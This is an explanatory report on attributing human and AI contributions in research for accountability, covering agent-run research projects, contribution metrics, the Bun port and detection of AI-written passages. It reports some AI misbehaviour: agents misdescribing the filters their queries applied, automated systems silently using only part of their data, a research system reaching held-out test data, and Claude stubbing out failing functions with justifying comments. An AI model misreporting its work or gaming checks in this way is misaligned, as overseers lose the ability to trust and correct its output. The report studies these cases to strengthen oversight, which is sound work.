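# Attributing human and AI contributions in research for accountability

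## What mixed human and AI research is and what accountability requires

Mixed work is text, code or research to which both people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems contributed. For example, a person may have chosen a paper's question, an AI system may have written the code, and both may have worked on the text. Attribution is a statement of which person or AI system made which contribution, with the evidence for it. Accountability means that an identified person or organisation must explain, correct and bear consequences for a piece of work. Attribution can help with accountability, but either can exist without the other. A university can hold an author to account for a paper without knowing who wrote any line of it. There can also be a complete record of who wrote each line without anyone being required to answer for the paper.

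The AI share of such work has grown quickly, at least at the companies that build the systems. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

### How people and agents divide a project

Much mixed human and AI research now uses agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with many steps, such as editing files and running experiments. In a computational research project, agents can take part in choosing a question, designing a study, writing code, running experiments, analysing the results, and writing and checking the paper.

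In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail who did what. Their system, which they built at the company Sakana AI, did much of the work on a paper about Error Diffusion, a way of training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method. The artificial-life conference ALIFE accepted the paper in 2026. People chose the research direction and the benchmarks. They also wrote the initial rubrics, which were conditions an implementation had to meet before a good score counted as progress. One rubric barred automatic differentiation because it would have reintroduced backpropagation. Within those limits, the system's agents proposed variants, wrote the training code, ran the experiments, investigated failures and drew the plots. Partway through, people moved the best version to reinforcement learning and prepared the test environments,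 and the agents then adapted the method again. The agents also produced a draft manuscript.

People did the final checking, and it changed the claims. They compared the code with the hypotheses, the tables with the code's output, and each reference with the sentence that cited it. They also added statistical analyses, and where the draft said one method "significantly" exceeded another, they wrote that the two performed on par. Lange and colleagues found that people inserted words equal to 17.5% of the draft's length and deleted 10.7% before submission, then inserted 32.8% and deleted 15.6% after peer review. These percentages are a poor guide to the importance of the edits, since changing a few words can reverse a claim that one method is better than another.

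*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between people and agents differently. Before each round of research, an agent proposes hypotheses and a scientist selects, edits or replaces them. Other agents then search the literature, write and run the analyses, and criticise the work until the round ends. The software saves every step as a checkpoint, and the scientist can ask a separate "audit agent" about the saved history. This spares the scientist from reading tens of thousands of lines of code, but much of what the scientist knows about the analysis then comes through another AI system.

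Some projects leave people with less to do. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which human operators supplied hardware, budgets and topics while agents wrote 936 studies. The quality of such work is a separate question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credits. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors firmly rejected both of the resulting papers, largely because of poor research judgement. The test covered only two papers, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used.

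People can still influence research when every task is automated. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, submitted three manuscripts to a workshop without changing their system's text, but they had picked the most promising outputs at each stage. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, therefore record which person or system performs each activity and which has authority over the decisions that follow. An agent may run an experiment that only a person can approve, and a project description that lists only the tasks will omit that person's authority.

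### A hypothetical case: the wrong data filter

Suppose one researcher and one agent produce a paper of 200 sentences, 4,000 lines of code and 12 experiments. The researcher chose the question and approved the plan. The agent wrote much of the code, ran the experiments and drafted much of the text, and each edited the other's work. A filter near the start of the code is meant to remove duplicate records, but it also removes valid ones. Months after publication, another scientist reruns the analysis with a corrected filter, and the main result changes. A reader of the paper cannot tell whether the researcher or the agent wrote the faulty filter.

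The case is realistic. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) lists missing filters among the common errors in AI-generated data analyses. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), AI reviewers that read and ran the code of data-analysis projects found problems that human reviewers had not raised, including observations dropped without warning and code that ran without errors but computed the wrong quantity. In a biology example from a newspaper report by 张 (2026), *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化*, a Stanford geneticist gave the AI system Kosmos a dataset of 30 million rows. Kosmos at first ignored a column that separated two types of DNA region, and the geneticist noticed and corrected the mistake.

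*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) explains why nobody may notice when an AI agent's query is faulty. A query with the wrong filter still runs and returns a plausible number. An agent can write that it excluded certain records when its query included them, so a reader who checks only the prose will find nothing wrong. The faulty query may even give the correct answer on one version of the data and a wrong one on the next.

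### What accountability may need

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) combines two older ideas of accountability. The political scientist Mark Bovens describes a relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which may question, judge and sometimes punish the actor. For the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it by acting faultily. In the filter case, the actor is presumably the researcher, and the forum could be a journal, an employer or a funder. The forum needs different information depending on what it wants to do.

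**Finding where the error entered.** The filter may have gone wrong in the researcher's instruction, in the agent's first version of the code or in a later edit by either of them. To prevent a repeat, someone has to know which. In a real case, Queen and colleagues' audit agents found that the system had gained access to test data while it was still developing a model. Test data should stay out of reach until the final scoring. The team located the round in which this happened, went back to an earlier checkpoint, tightened the restrictions on the agents and reran the affected research.

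Finding everything the error affected means tracing the filter's output forward to the experiments that used it, then to the figures and sentences that rest on those experiments. Nine of the 12 experiments may need rerunning, or only two. A chain of links between data, code, results and claims helps with this search, and it doesn't matter here who wrote the filter. The system of Lange and colleagues maps each claim in a manuscript to its source. In the experiment that Maier describes, the agents kept a ledger that tied 1.92 million reported numbers to output files.

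**Naming who must answer.** Cooper and colleagues point out that an accountable actor need not have caused the harm directly. An organisation can give someone that role because of their position or their ability to explain. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for governing AI-assisted research, likewise holds that researchers may delegate both tasks and the supervision of those tasks, and still be accountable for the work. Lange and colleagues accept this responsibility for their ALIFE paper, as publishers generally require of human authors. The accountable person is obvious when there is one researcher but may not be when there are twenty authors, which is the old problem of "many hands". *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) proposes that standards specify which human must verify each AI contribution. Blaming the agent does not solve the problem, and Cooper and colleagues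 treat using the computer as a scapegoat as a barrier to accountability because it hides the people who could answer.

**Judging whether that person acted carelessly.** The forum needs to know what the researcher knew, what they checked and what they could have checked. For research funded by the US Public Health Service, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rule *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) sets a fairly high bar. Falsification includes omitting data so that the research record misrepresents the research, and the wrong filter did omit data. But a finding of misconduct also requires that the person departed significantly from accepted practice and acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. HHS defines recklessness as "indifference to a known risk" of misconduct, and it doesn't count honest error as misconduct. A researcher who saw a warning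 that a third of the records had vanished and published anyway is much closer to recklessness than one who tested the filter on a sample that happened not to reveal the problem. An employer or journal may still object to carelessness that falls short of this bar.

Carelessness also differs from ignorance. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes interviews that test whether teams understand their own AI-assisted work. In one of its examples, a team ran a set of tests twice and left out the first run, which showed a six-point swing on one benchmark. The team's analysis of the anomaly was flawed, but the team passed because the engineer could explain the reasoning. The auditors would treat the flaw as a lapse of diligence. A forum should also ask whether the person could have done the check. Zheng and colleagues warn that human approval becomes a formality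 when the person cannot inspect the evidence or overrule the agent, and that others may then blame that person for something outside their control. The problem may be worse when agents do safety research, because *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that reviewers may struggle to spot errors that do not resemble human ones.

In practice, one of these needs can be met while another is not. The researcher's name is on the paper from the first day, but the origin of the filter may never be known. An investigator can also trace the damage fully and still not know whether anyone was careless.

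Credit is recognition for contributing. Zheng and colleagues note that CRediT, a standard list of contributor roles, may not capture who authorised the important decisions. Copyright determines who owns the text or code and may license it, but it doesn't affect who must correct the filter.

### The finished product, provenance records and declarations

The evidence comes from three places. One is the finished product, meaning the published text and code. Stylometry means inferring who or what wrote a text or program from its measurable features, and a detector is a program that scores how likely it is that an AI model produced it. Anyone with the code and data can also rerun the filter, which can expose the error. The product gives weaker evidence of how the work was done. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether an AI auditor could recognise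 flawed methods in the output of two automated research systems. The auditor was right 51% of the time with only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code as well. The two systems had sometimes used only part of the data they received without mentioning it in the paper, which is similar to the filter case.

A provenance record is information stored during the work about what was produced, when, by which person or model, and from what inputs. Examples include agents' logs and commit histories, which list each saved set of changes to a code base with an author name and a message. In a study by Queen and colleagues, some participants had an audit agent with access to the full records, and others had only the paper and code. Of the findings participants reported, the proportion that matched deliberately inserted errors was nine times as high in the group with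 the audit agent. The comparison does not separate the effect of the records from the effect of the AI help in reading them.

A declaration is an author's own statement of how AI was used. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) examined declarations in 160 papers and sorted 159 of the papers by AI's largest role. AI helped with writing in 61 papers, with code in 37, and with the research in another 37. In the remaining 24, it did research work largely on its own. The wording of declarations is often loose, and an author can write that AI "helped" run experiments when it ran nearly all of them.

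Other declarations go further. *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (2026) states that OpenAI's Codex helped to design the experiments, write the programs, interpret the results and draft much of the text. Its authors take responsibility for the claims and admit that they did not consistently keep the exact model versions. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) also states that the first author read, ran and corrected the scripts before using their output. In the filter case, a statement like that would help in judging the researcher but would not identify who wrote the faulty line.

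### How to measure a detector's errors

Four measures describe how far to trust a detector. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 sentences whose true origin is known.

| | Labelled AI-written | Labelled human-written | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Really AI-written | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Really human-written | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

- **Base rate** is the share of AI-written items among all the items examined: 200 of 1,000, or 20%.
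- **False positive rate** is the share of human-written items that the detector wrongly labels as AI-written: 40 of 800, or 5%.
- **Precision** is the share of items labelled as AI-written that really are: 180 of 220, or about 82%.
- **AUC** is the probability that the detector scores a random AI item above a random human item. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

People easily confuse the false positive rate with the chance that an accusation is wrong. In the table the false positive rate is 5%, yet 18% of the sentences with an AI label are human work. The link between the two runs through the base rate. If *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of AI-written items that the detector catches (here 90%) and *f* the false positive rate, then

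precision = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With the same detector and a base rate of 2%, precision falls to about 27%, so nearly three in four accusations would be false.

AUC cannot be calculated from the table because it depends on the detector's scores. The table shows the results at one cutoff, the score above which the detector applies the AI label. A stricter cutoff would change the counts but not the AUC, so two systems with similar AUCs can make very different numbers of false accusations. Yamada and colleagues report a similar case in peer review, where a false positive is a paper that a reviewer would accept but that should be rejected. Their automated reviewer had an AUC of 0.69 on papers from 2017 to 2024, close to the 0.65 of human reviewers in an earlier study at another conference, but its false positive rate was 45%, compared with 17% for the humans.

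## Choosing what to count as a contribution

The AI share of a piece of mixed work depends on the unit of contribution. Suppose a full record of the filter case exists, and an investigator takes these totals from it:

| Unit | Count | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lines of code the agent wrote | 3,600 of 4,000 | 90% |
| Experiments the agent ran | 12 of 12 | 100% |
| Requirements the agent introduced | 10 of 40 | 25% |
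| Lines of code the researcher read | 400 of 4,000 | 10% |

A requirement is a condition the work has to meet, such as "remove duplicate records". The researcher could honestly say the agent did 25% of the work, or 90%, or all of it.

None of these totals shows who caused the faulty filter. The 90% means that the agent probably wrote any line picked at random, but an investigator who has the record can look up who wrote the filter. Even then, whoever wrote the line may not be the source of the mistake. The researcher may have asked the agent to remove duplicates, and the agent may have decided that two records with the same patient number are duplicates. In that case, the mistake was one of the agent's 10 requirements. If the researcher dictated that rule, the agent only put it into code.

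The 10% is the most relevant figure for judging whether the researcher was careless, because it measures how much of the code they checked. But it also matters which 400 lines they read. Picking lines at random would have given them a one in ten chance of reading any given line, but if they had read every line that drops records, they would have read the filter, and 10% might have been a sensible amount of checking. A test comparing the number of records before and after the filter could also have exposed the problem without anyone reading the code.

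Another weakness of line counts is that they depend on the rule for crediting edits. If the researcher reformats 1,000 of the agent's lines, a tool that assigns each line to its last editor will put the agent's share at 65% instead of 90%, even though the program does exactly what it did before.

*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which discusses AI-assisted research in information theory, recommends a larger unit when a project has distinct parts, such as a lemma, a counterexample or a whole proof in a mathematical paper. If the contributions of people and AI are too intertwined to separate, it suggests describing everyone's role in the paper as a whole and identifying any decisive contributions. It also treats checking separately from origin, so a proof generated by AI is still AI-generated after a person verifies it. By the same reasoning, a researcher who had approved the agent's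 filter would not have become its author, though they would have been more accountable for it.

### Measuring information

Counting words or lines can hide who contributed the ideas. *Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a peer reviewer who notices that a proof fails in one case and asks a language model to expand the point into a full review. A word count would attribute most of the review to the model, even though the reviewer found the flaw.

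Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, try to capture this with information theory. A language model gives each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) a probability. The less probable a word is, the more information it carries: a word with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 carries 10 bits. Adding up the bits over a whole text *y* gives its self-information, *I*(*y*). The calculation is then repeated with the person's prompt *x* in front of the model, which gives *I*(*y*|*x*). The difference between the two is the mutual information between prompt and text, and the human share is

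human share = (*I*(*y*) − *I*(*y*|*x*)) / *I*(*y*).

Suppose a text takes 1,000 bits to encode without the prompt and 700 bits with it. The prompt accounts for 300 of the 1,000 bits, so the human share is 30%.

To test the measure, Xie and colleagues collected 2,000 each of paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. They asked models to polish the full document, or to write a new one from a summary, a title or (except for poems) a subject of a few words. Scores generally fell in that order, as they should if less human input means less human contribution. In 95.93% of 1,500 pairs of texts, human annotators agreed with the measure about which text had the larger human contribution. But the study's design made high agreement more likely, because the annotators' instructions used the measure's own definition of human contribution, a ratio of information, and the pairs included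 only texts whose scores differed by more than 0.1.

The score can also change when the person's input does not. Xie and colleagues found that the human share falls when the model writes a longer article from the same title, or when it writes at a higher temperature, which makes its word choices more random. This is reasonable for a measure of the proportion of information in the output, but awkward for accountability, since a researcher's share would depend partly on the length of the agent's output.

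A more serious problem is that information need not be important. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, added eight random strings such as "PX-7A9-A11" to a prompt that otherwise gave only a title, and asked the model to include them in its article. A model can copy such a string almost perfectly from the prompt but can hardly guess it otherwise. In a test on 30 news items, adding the strings raised the human share by 20 percentage points, while giving the model a summary of the article instead of a title raised it by only 17.

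Amin and colleagues also scored the same articles twice, changing only the prompt that the scoring model could see. For articles by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average human share was 85% with the full prompt and 15% with the random strings removed. A company with complete logs and an auditor who saw only part of the prompt could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same text.

This happens because the score for a whole text is an average of the scores of its parts, weighted by how much information each part carries. In an example from the paper, the body of an article carries 400 units of information with a human share of 40%, and a list of random strings carries 100 units with a human share of 95%. The overall human share is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 95% = 51%, so the meaningless strings add 11 points. In the filter case, the instruction "one patient can have several valid records" might have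 prevented the error, but because it is only a few ordinary words, it would barely affect the score, and a pasted list of file names could affect it far more.

The measure also assumes that a person wrote the prompt. Amin and colleagues prove that if a machine could have written the prompt, any method that uses only the transcript must, in the worst case, be wrong by at least half of the contribution in question. This is a practical problem for projects in which one agent writes instructions for another. Xie and colleagues also leave computer code for future work, so the measure was not designed for the filter.

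Sharma and colleagues' own method, Value Over Language Model (VOLM), counts content instead of wording. Their objection to the earlier measure is that it compares a text with what a model would write given no context, when even the laziest user has to state the task. VOLM uses the task description as its baseline and works as follows:

1. A model writes a reference document from the task description alone.
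2. The method extracts the content of the real document and of the reference, for example as lists of claims.
3. A model rebuilds both documents from their lists, and the method measures how surprising each rebuilt version is, given the task description.
4. If the real document's version is more surprising, the method removes some content from both lists and repeats the comparison. It stops when a statistical test finds no difference.

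The score is the fraction of a document's content that has been removed when the document stops standing out. If a document contains ten claims and stops standing out once six are removed, it scores 0.6. Paraphrasing or translating a document had little effect on its score in Sharma and colleagues' tests on news articles, peer reviews and essays.

VOLM would probably credit the peer reviewer for finding the flaw. It is less suited to assigning fault, because it measures how far a document departs from what a model would have written anyway. An unusual mistake could raise the score just as an unusual insight could, while a routine but correct filter would add almost nothing to it.

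An older measure applies information theory to decisions. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) defines the human share as the fraction of the uncertainty about the final action that remains once the automated system's part is known. If a researcher approves every proposal an agent makes, the proposals predict the outcome perfectly and the researcher's share is zero. The measure is useful for describing rubber-stamping, which the text measures cannot detect. But it is an average over many decisions made under stable conditions, so it can describe a researcher's habits but not their part in one faulty filter.

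### Measuring requirements with CoTrace

Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, count who shaped the goals of a project. Their program, CoTrace, reads the conversation between a person and a model and uses other language models as judges. It has four stages:

1. **Actions and outcomes.** The judge splits each message into small actions, such as asking for a table or providing code, and links them to the outcome the conversation is meant to produce. It labels an action as "shaper" if it proposes goals or conditions, "executor" if it carries them out, and "other" if it does neither.
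2. **Requirements.** The judge breaks each outcome into requirements that a reviewer could mark as met or not met. It records when someone creates, revises or deletes one.
3. **Influence.** The judge looks for earlier actions that led to each requirement. Influence is direct if the action states or changes the requirement, and indirect if it provides context that prompts someone to think of it. Indirect influence scores 1 to 3 and direct influence scores 4 or 5.
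4. **Contribution.** The program adds up the scores for each speaker in each role.

In symbols, the contribution of speaker *p* in role *ρ* to requirement *r* is

*M*(*p*, *ρ*, *r*) = Σ *I*(*a* → *r*),

where the sum covers every action *a* that the speaker took in that role, and *I*(*a* → *r*) is the action's influence score. Adding these results over all the requirements gives the speaker's contribution to the outcome.

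For instance, suppose the agent mentions that some patients appear twice in the data and suggests a clean-up, and the researcher then asks it to remove duplicates. If the judge gives the agent 2 points for indirect influence and the researcher 5 for direct influence, the researcher's share of shaping this requirement is 5/7, or 71%. Counting only who stated the requirement would have given the researcher 100%.

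Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 logs of people using commercial chatbots for programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The models accounted for 11–26% of goal shaping, depending on the task, and 96–99% of execution. Their share of goal shaping grew as the goals became more specific. They rarely set the overall aim, but they introduced 47% of the individual requirements in data analysis, 38% in planning and 33% in writing. In the filter case, the definition of a duplicate is the kind of requirement that a person may leave to the model. In simulated projects, models introduced 31% of requirements under ordinary conditions and 70% when the simulated user gave vaguer instructions.

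Autonomous agents seemed to shape goals much less than chatbots did, introducing about 6% of requirements in data analysis. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that agents show less initiative in setting goals, but CoTrace may also miss some of the agents' decisions. It counts only conditions that appear in the conversation, and its judge is instructed to leave out implementation methods. If an agent silently chooses a rule for duplicates, for example, CoTrace may not count that decision. When Kim and colleagues made simulated agents send a message before each tool use, the agents' share of requirements rose from 24.5% to 42.9%. Some of that increase may be new initiative, and some may be decisions the agents would otherwise have made without comment. The figure of 10 requirements out of 40 in the filter case could be too low for the same reason.

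People may not notice how much a model decides. In one study, 10 participants each planned a trip with a language model, rated both parties' contributions from 1 to 5, and rated them again after seeing an analysis by a tool called CoTrace. On average, they lowered the rating of their own part in execution by 1.8 points and raised the model's by 0.5. Nine of the 10 said the tool had shown them something they had missed. The sample was small, and seeing the tool's scores may have swayed the second ratings. One participant also complained that the tool ignored the mental work of choosing among the model's suggestions, which is a gap if a project depends on a person's judgment.

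CoTrace's reliance on an AI judge is a further reason for caution. One of its developers checked samples of the output and found 97% of goals, 92% of requirements and 95% of influence labels valid. But other judges divided the same conversations differently. The default judge, GPT-5.2, had 70% agreement with Claude 4.5 Sonnet on requirements and only 28% with the small model Llama-3.1-8B. Llama found about 2.7 times as many requirements as GPT-5.2 and more often treated the assistant's messages as their origin (77% compared with 37%). The broad findings are less sensitive to labelling errors. When Kim and colleagues deliberately corrupted 30% of the judge's labels, each of the four main patterns still appeared in at least 86% of trials. CoTrace is therefore more useful for finding the part of a long log that someone should read than for deciding whether an agent's share was 25% or 35%.

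Tracing contributions also doesn't determine what their consequences should be. Two graduate students acting as teaching assistants used CoTrace to review the same student's conversations with a chatbot. One gave the student's assignment a score of 0, and the other left it at 100.

### How people judge credit

The credit people give depends on the kind of contribution, not only on the amount of work. *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025) surveyed 155 IBM employees who had used generative AI. Each participant imagined writing a document with either an AI system or a human colleague, and rated how much authorship the partner deserved for various contributions. On average, participants judged that contributions of content, such as new ideas, deserved secondary authorship, while changes to form, such as better grammar or a clearer structure, deserved an acknowledgement.

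An AI system usually received less credit than a colleague for the same work. On average, a colleague who wrote half of the text was credited as an equal author, while an AI system that did so was credited as a secondary author. For new ideas and fact-checking, however, the difference was not statistically significant. An AI system received more credit for writing a complete text unprompted than for writing one on request.

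Participants based credit on more than who had produced what. Some cited the effort a person puts into writing, and others said that a human decides to publish and has to answer for the result. Credit is a poor substitute for attribution because a low rating for the AI might mean either that it did little or that the participant thought a machine could not take responsibility. The survey may also have biased participants in their own favour, because it asked them to imagine that the document was theirs.

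*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) presented people with stories in which a human user and an AI system swapped roles. When the AI had a medium degree of agency, participants assigned more causality and blame to whichever of the two carried out the hacking in the story. If people judge research the same way, they will tend to blame whoever typed the faulty filter, even if the other party supplied the rule behind it. Journals and employers should be wary of this when agents do most of the typing.

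People's own accounts of what they contributed are also unreliable. *Authorship Drift* (2026) notes that earlier studies found differences between how much authorship writers claimed and how much they had objectively contributed.

### A hard case: the Bun port

Bun is a program for running and building software written in JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervised the conversion of 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once at the busiest times. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so this is an insider's account, but it is unusually specific about who did what.

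Measured by lines of code, the port is almost entirely AI work. When the code was wrong, Sumner's approach was to correct the process that produced it instead of editing the code by hand.

Sumner's share is much larger if we count decisions. He chose to convert the whole program at once and to keep its structure, and he decided when the result was good enough to merge. Before the work began, he and Claude spent about three hours discussing how to match Zig patterns to Rust ones, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other copies of Claude. Later, Claude began replacing functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner added a one-sentence rule to the AI reviewers' instructions, and both practices stopped within a few hours, but a line count would give that rule no weight.

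Counting information would give yet another answer. The Rust code follows the Zig code closely, so anyone with the Zig version could predict much of the Rust. If a measure like that of Xie and colleagues worked for code, it would presumably treat the port much like polishing an existing document and give a high share to whoever wrote the original. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun himself, before language models could help.

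Checking is the hardest contribution to express as a share. Two AI reviewers examined every line before Claude committed it, and the existing test suite made more than a million checks. Sumner says he read "a lot of the code" alongside the original but doesn't say how much. He cannot have read it all during the port, since that would have meant reading more than one line per second, day and night, for 11 days.

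The port introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and then broke), and the team has fixed all of them. One of these shows how little a line count helps with tracing an error. Bun stores long file names in blocks, and the Zig code gave each block room for 2,048 entries. Claude put in a temporary value of 64 and never replaced it. This cut the number of names Bun could hold from about 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The smaller value also exposed an old indexing mistake that Claude had copied from the Zig code. A line count would attribute both faults to Claude, but a comparison with the Zig version shows that only the temporary value was new. Sumner should answer for the port because he supervised and merged it, whatever percentage of the work is attributed to Claude.

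### Matching the unit to the accountability need

The rule is to identify what the forum has to decide, then count as a contribution anything that could change that decision. The table applies this rule to the faulty filter.

| Accountability need | Unit to use | What to establish about the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Find where the error entered | Decisions and edits that affected the faulty part | Who defined a duplicate, and who wrote and last changed the code |
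| Find everything the error affected | Results that depend on the faulty part | Which of the 12 experiments used the filtered data |
| Name who must answer | Authority and accepted responsibility | Who approved the plan and submitted the paper |
| Judge carelessness | Checks that people made or could have made | Whether the researcher read or tested the filter, and what warnings they saw |
| Give credit | Ideas, requirements, writing and checking, each described separately | Usually nothing, since the filter is a small part of the paper |

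Line-level records help with the first of these needs, but only if they also preserve the instructions that led to each line. On who must answer for the work, *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that accountability should focus on the roles AI plays and on the judgments a person must clearly own.

A general declaration has to serve several of these needs, because the people writing it cannot know which error someone will later find. Reporting several units is therefore better than combining them into one number. IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work* describes a questionnaire that covers how much work the person did relative to the AI, what the AI contributed, and who reviewed and approved the result. The Agents4Science conference's scale of AI involvement has a separate rating for each stage of the research. In the filter case, such a declaration could report that the agent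 wrote 90% of the code and that the researcher read 10% of it, and it should name the files the researcher read.

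## Finding AI-written passages in prose

If nobody recorded how a paper was written, an investigator who wants to know which passages an AI system wrote has only the text to work from. A detector that gives the whole paper a single score is of little use, because the investigator needs to know who wrote each part, for example that the researcher wrote the first 40 sentences and the AI system wrote the next 35. Most methods score each sentence, look for places where the scores shift, and label each stretch between those places as human or AI. They work on prose that has no watermark, which is a hidden signal that a developer builds into a model's output.

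### Scoring a sentence

Many of these methods use or adapt the score from *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023). The idea, as *Glimpse* (2024) summarises it, is that machines favour words that a language model finds probable in their context, while people do not necessarily do so. For a sentence of *n* tokens, the score is

score = (1/*n*) Σ [log *p*(*t*) − *e*(*t*)].

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability a language model assigns to the token at position *t* based on the preceding text, and *e*(*t*) is the average log probability of the tokens a model would generate at that position. AI-written text tends to score higher than human text.

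Suppose a model gives three possible next words the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Their base-2 logarithms are −1, −2 and −2, and the average, weighted by the probabilities, is −1.5. We subtract this average from the logarithm of the word the writer picked, so the most likely word adds 0.5 to the sum and either of the others subtracts 0.5. The subtraction matters because some words are predictable no matter who is writing. Almost everyone follows "the United States of" with "America", so the word's logarithm is high, but the average is nearly as high and the difference is close to zero.

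The score worked well on whole passages in its first tests. *Fast-DetectGPT* reports an AUC of 0.99 when the scoring model had written the text and 0.93 when a different model had. Single sentences are harder because each token's contribution is noisy and a short sentence has few tokens to average. If the tokens are about equally variable, the noise in the score shrinks with the square root of the length, so a sentence of 9 tokens has twice the noise of one with 36. *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared four detectors on texts of different lengths and found that AUC generally rose with length for all four.

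### Why labelling each sentence alone fails

The obvious method, labelling every sentence that scores above a cutoff as AI-written, produces a poor map even with a fairly good detector. Suppose a person wrote all 200 sentences of a paper, and the detector has a 5% false positive rate with errors falling at random. It will label about 10 sentences as AI-written. Most of them will have correctly labelled neighbours, so the map will show about 19 false changes of author.

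Li and colleagues tested documents with exactly one change of author and found that labelling sentences separately produced about 12 boundaries too many in stories and 7 too many in news articles. They also asked the language model that had written the AI part to identify its own sentences, and it marked 6 or 7 boundaries too many in both kinds of text. The results also depend heavily on the cutoff, and the best value is hard to know in advance.

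### Finding where the scores change

Neighbouring sentences usually have the same author, and a better method can use this. Li and colleagues borrow from change-point detection, a branch of statistics that looks for places where the average of a series shifts. For each possible cut, they calculate a quantity called CUSUM:

CUSUM = √(*LR* / (*L* + *R*)) × |left mean − right mean|,

where *L* and *R* are the numbers of sentences to the left and right of the cut. The second factor is large when the two sides have different average scores. The first is large when both sides contain many sentences, which makes their averages more reliable.

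Take six sentences with the scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0.

| Cut after sentence | Left mean | Right mean | CUSUM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

The best cut is after the third sentence, as a reader would guess. But some cut will always have the highest value, even if one person wrote everything, so the method also needs a threshold. Li and colleagues use √(log *N*) for a document of *N* sentences, which is 1.34 for six sentences. The highest value here is only 0.98, so the method would not cut this text. However, the theory behind the threshold assumes that the scores have been divided by their standard deviation. If that were 0.2, the CUSUM would rise from 0.98 to 4.9, well above the threshold.

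A document may have several boundaries, and one can make another harder to detect. Suppose an AI passage sits between two human passages, all three of equal length. If the method cuts at the start of the AI passage, it compares human sentences with a mixture that is half human, which halves the gap between the averages. To avoid this, the method draws 200 random stretches of the document, finds the best cut in each, and keeps the stretches whose CUSUM exceeds the threshold. It accepts the cut from the shortest of these, which is the least likely to contain a second boundary. It then repeats the search on either side of the cut until no stretch has a CUSUM above the threshold.

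Finally, the method scores each segment as a whole, sorts the segments into two groups by score, and labels the higher-scoring group as AI-written. If the method has made any cuts, it has to put at least one segment in the AI group, so a single false cut in a fully human paper guarantees a false AI label. If it has made no cuts, it classifies the whole document with the detector.

### Length weights and the optimality theorem

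The basic CUSUM gives a 5-token sentence the same weight as a 40-token one, although the shorter sentence's score is much noisier. A weighted version gives each sentence a weight *w*, replaces *L* and *R* with the total weights on each side, and uses weighted averages. The ideal weight is the inverse of the score's variance. Li and colleagues also use the sentence's length, or its length squared, as a stand-in. If a 40-token sentence scores 0.2 and a 5-token sentence scores 1.1, their ordinary average is 0.65, but their length-weighted average is 0.30, so the short sentence creates a boundary less easily.

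Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the weighted method finds the right number of boundaries with high probability. They also limit how far each estimated boundary can be from the true one. With inverse-variance weights, the total weight of the sentences between the two is at most a constant times

log(*N*/δ) / (*μ*ᴬ − *μ*ᴴ)²,

where δ is the allowed probability of failure, and *μ*ᴬ and *μ*ᴴ are the average scores of AI and human sentences. If a score's variance is inversely proportional to the sentence's length, the total weight is in effect the number of tokens on the wrong side of the boundary. Halving the gap between the average scores therefore quadruples the limit on misplaced tokens. A companion theorem shows that no method can do better than this in the worst case, except by a constant factor, and statisticians call such a method minimax optimal.

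The word "optimal" could easily mislead a journal editor or anyone else relying on the result. The theorem concerns the best use of a given detector's scores, so if the detector barely separates human from AI sentences, the best possible map may still be useless. The theorems also do not give the size of the constants, so an investigator cannot use them to show that a boundary is correct to within, say, three sentences.

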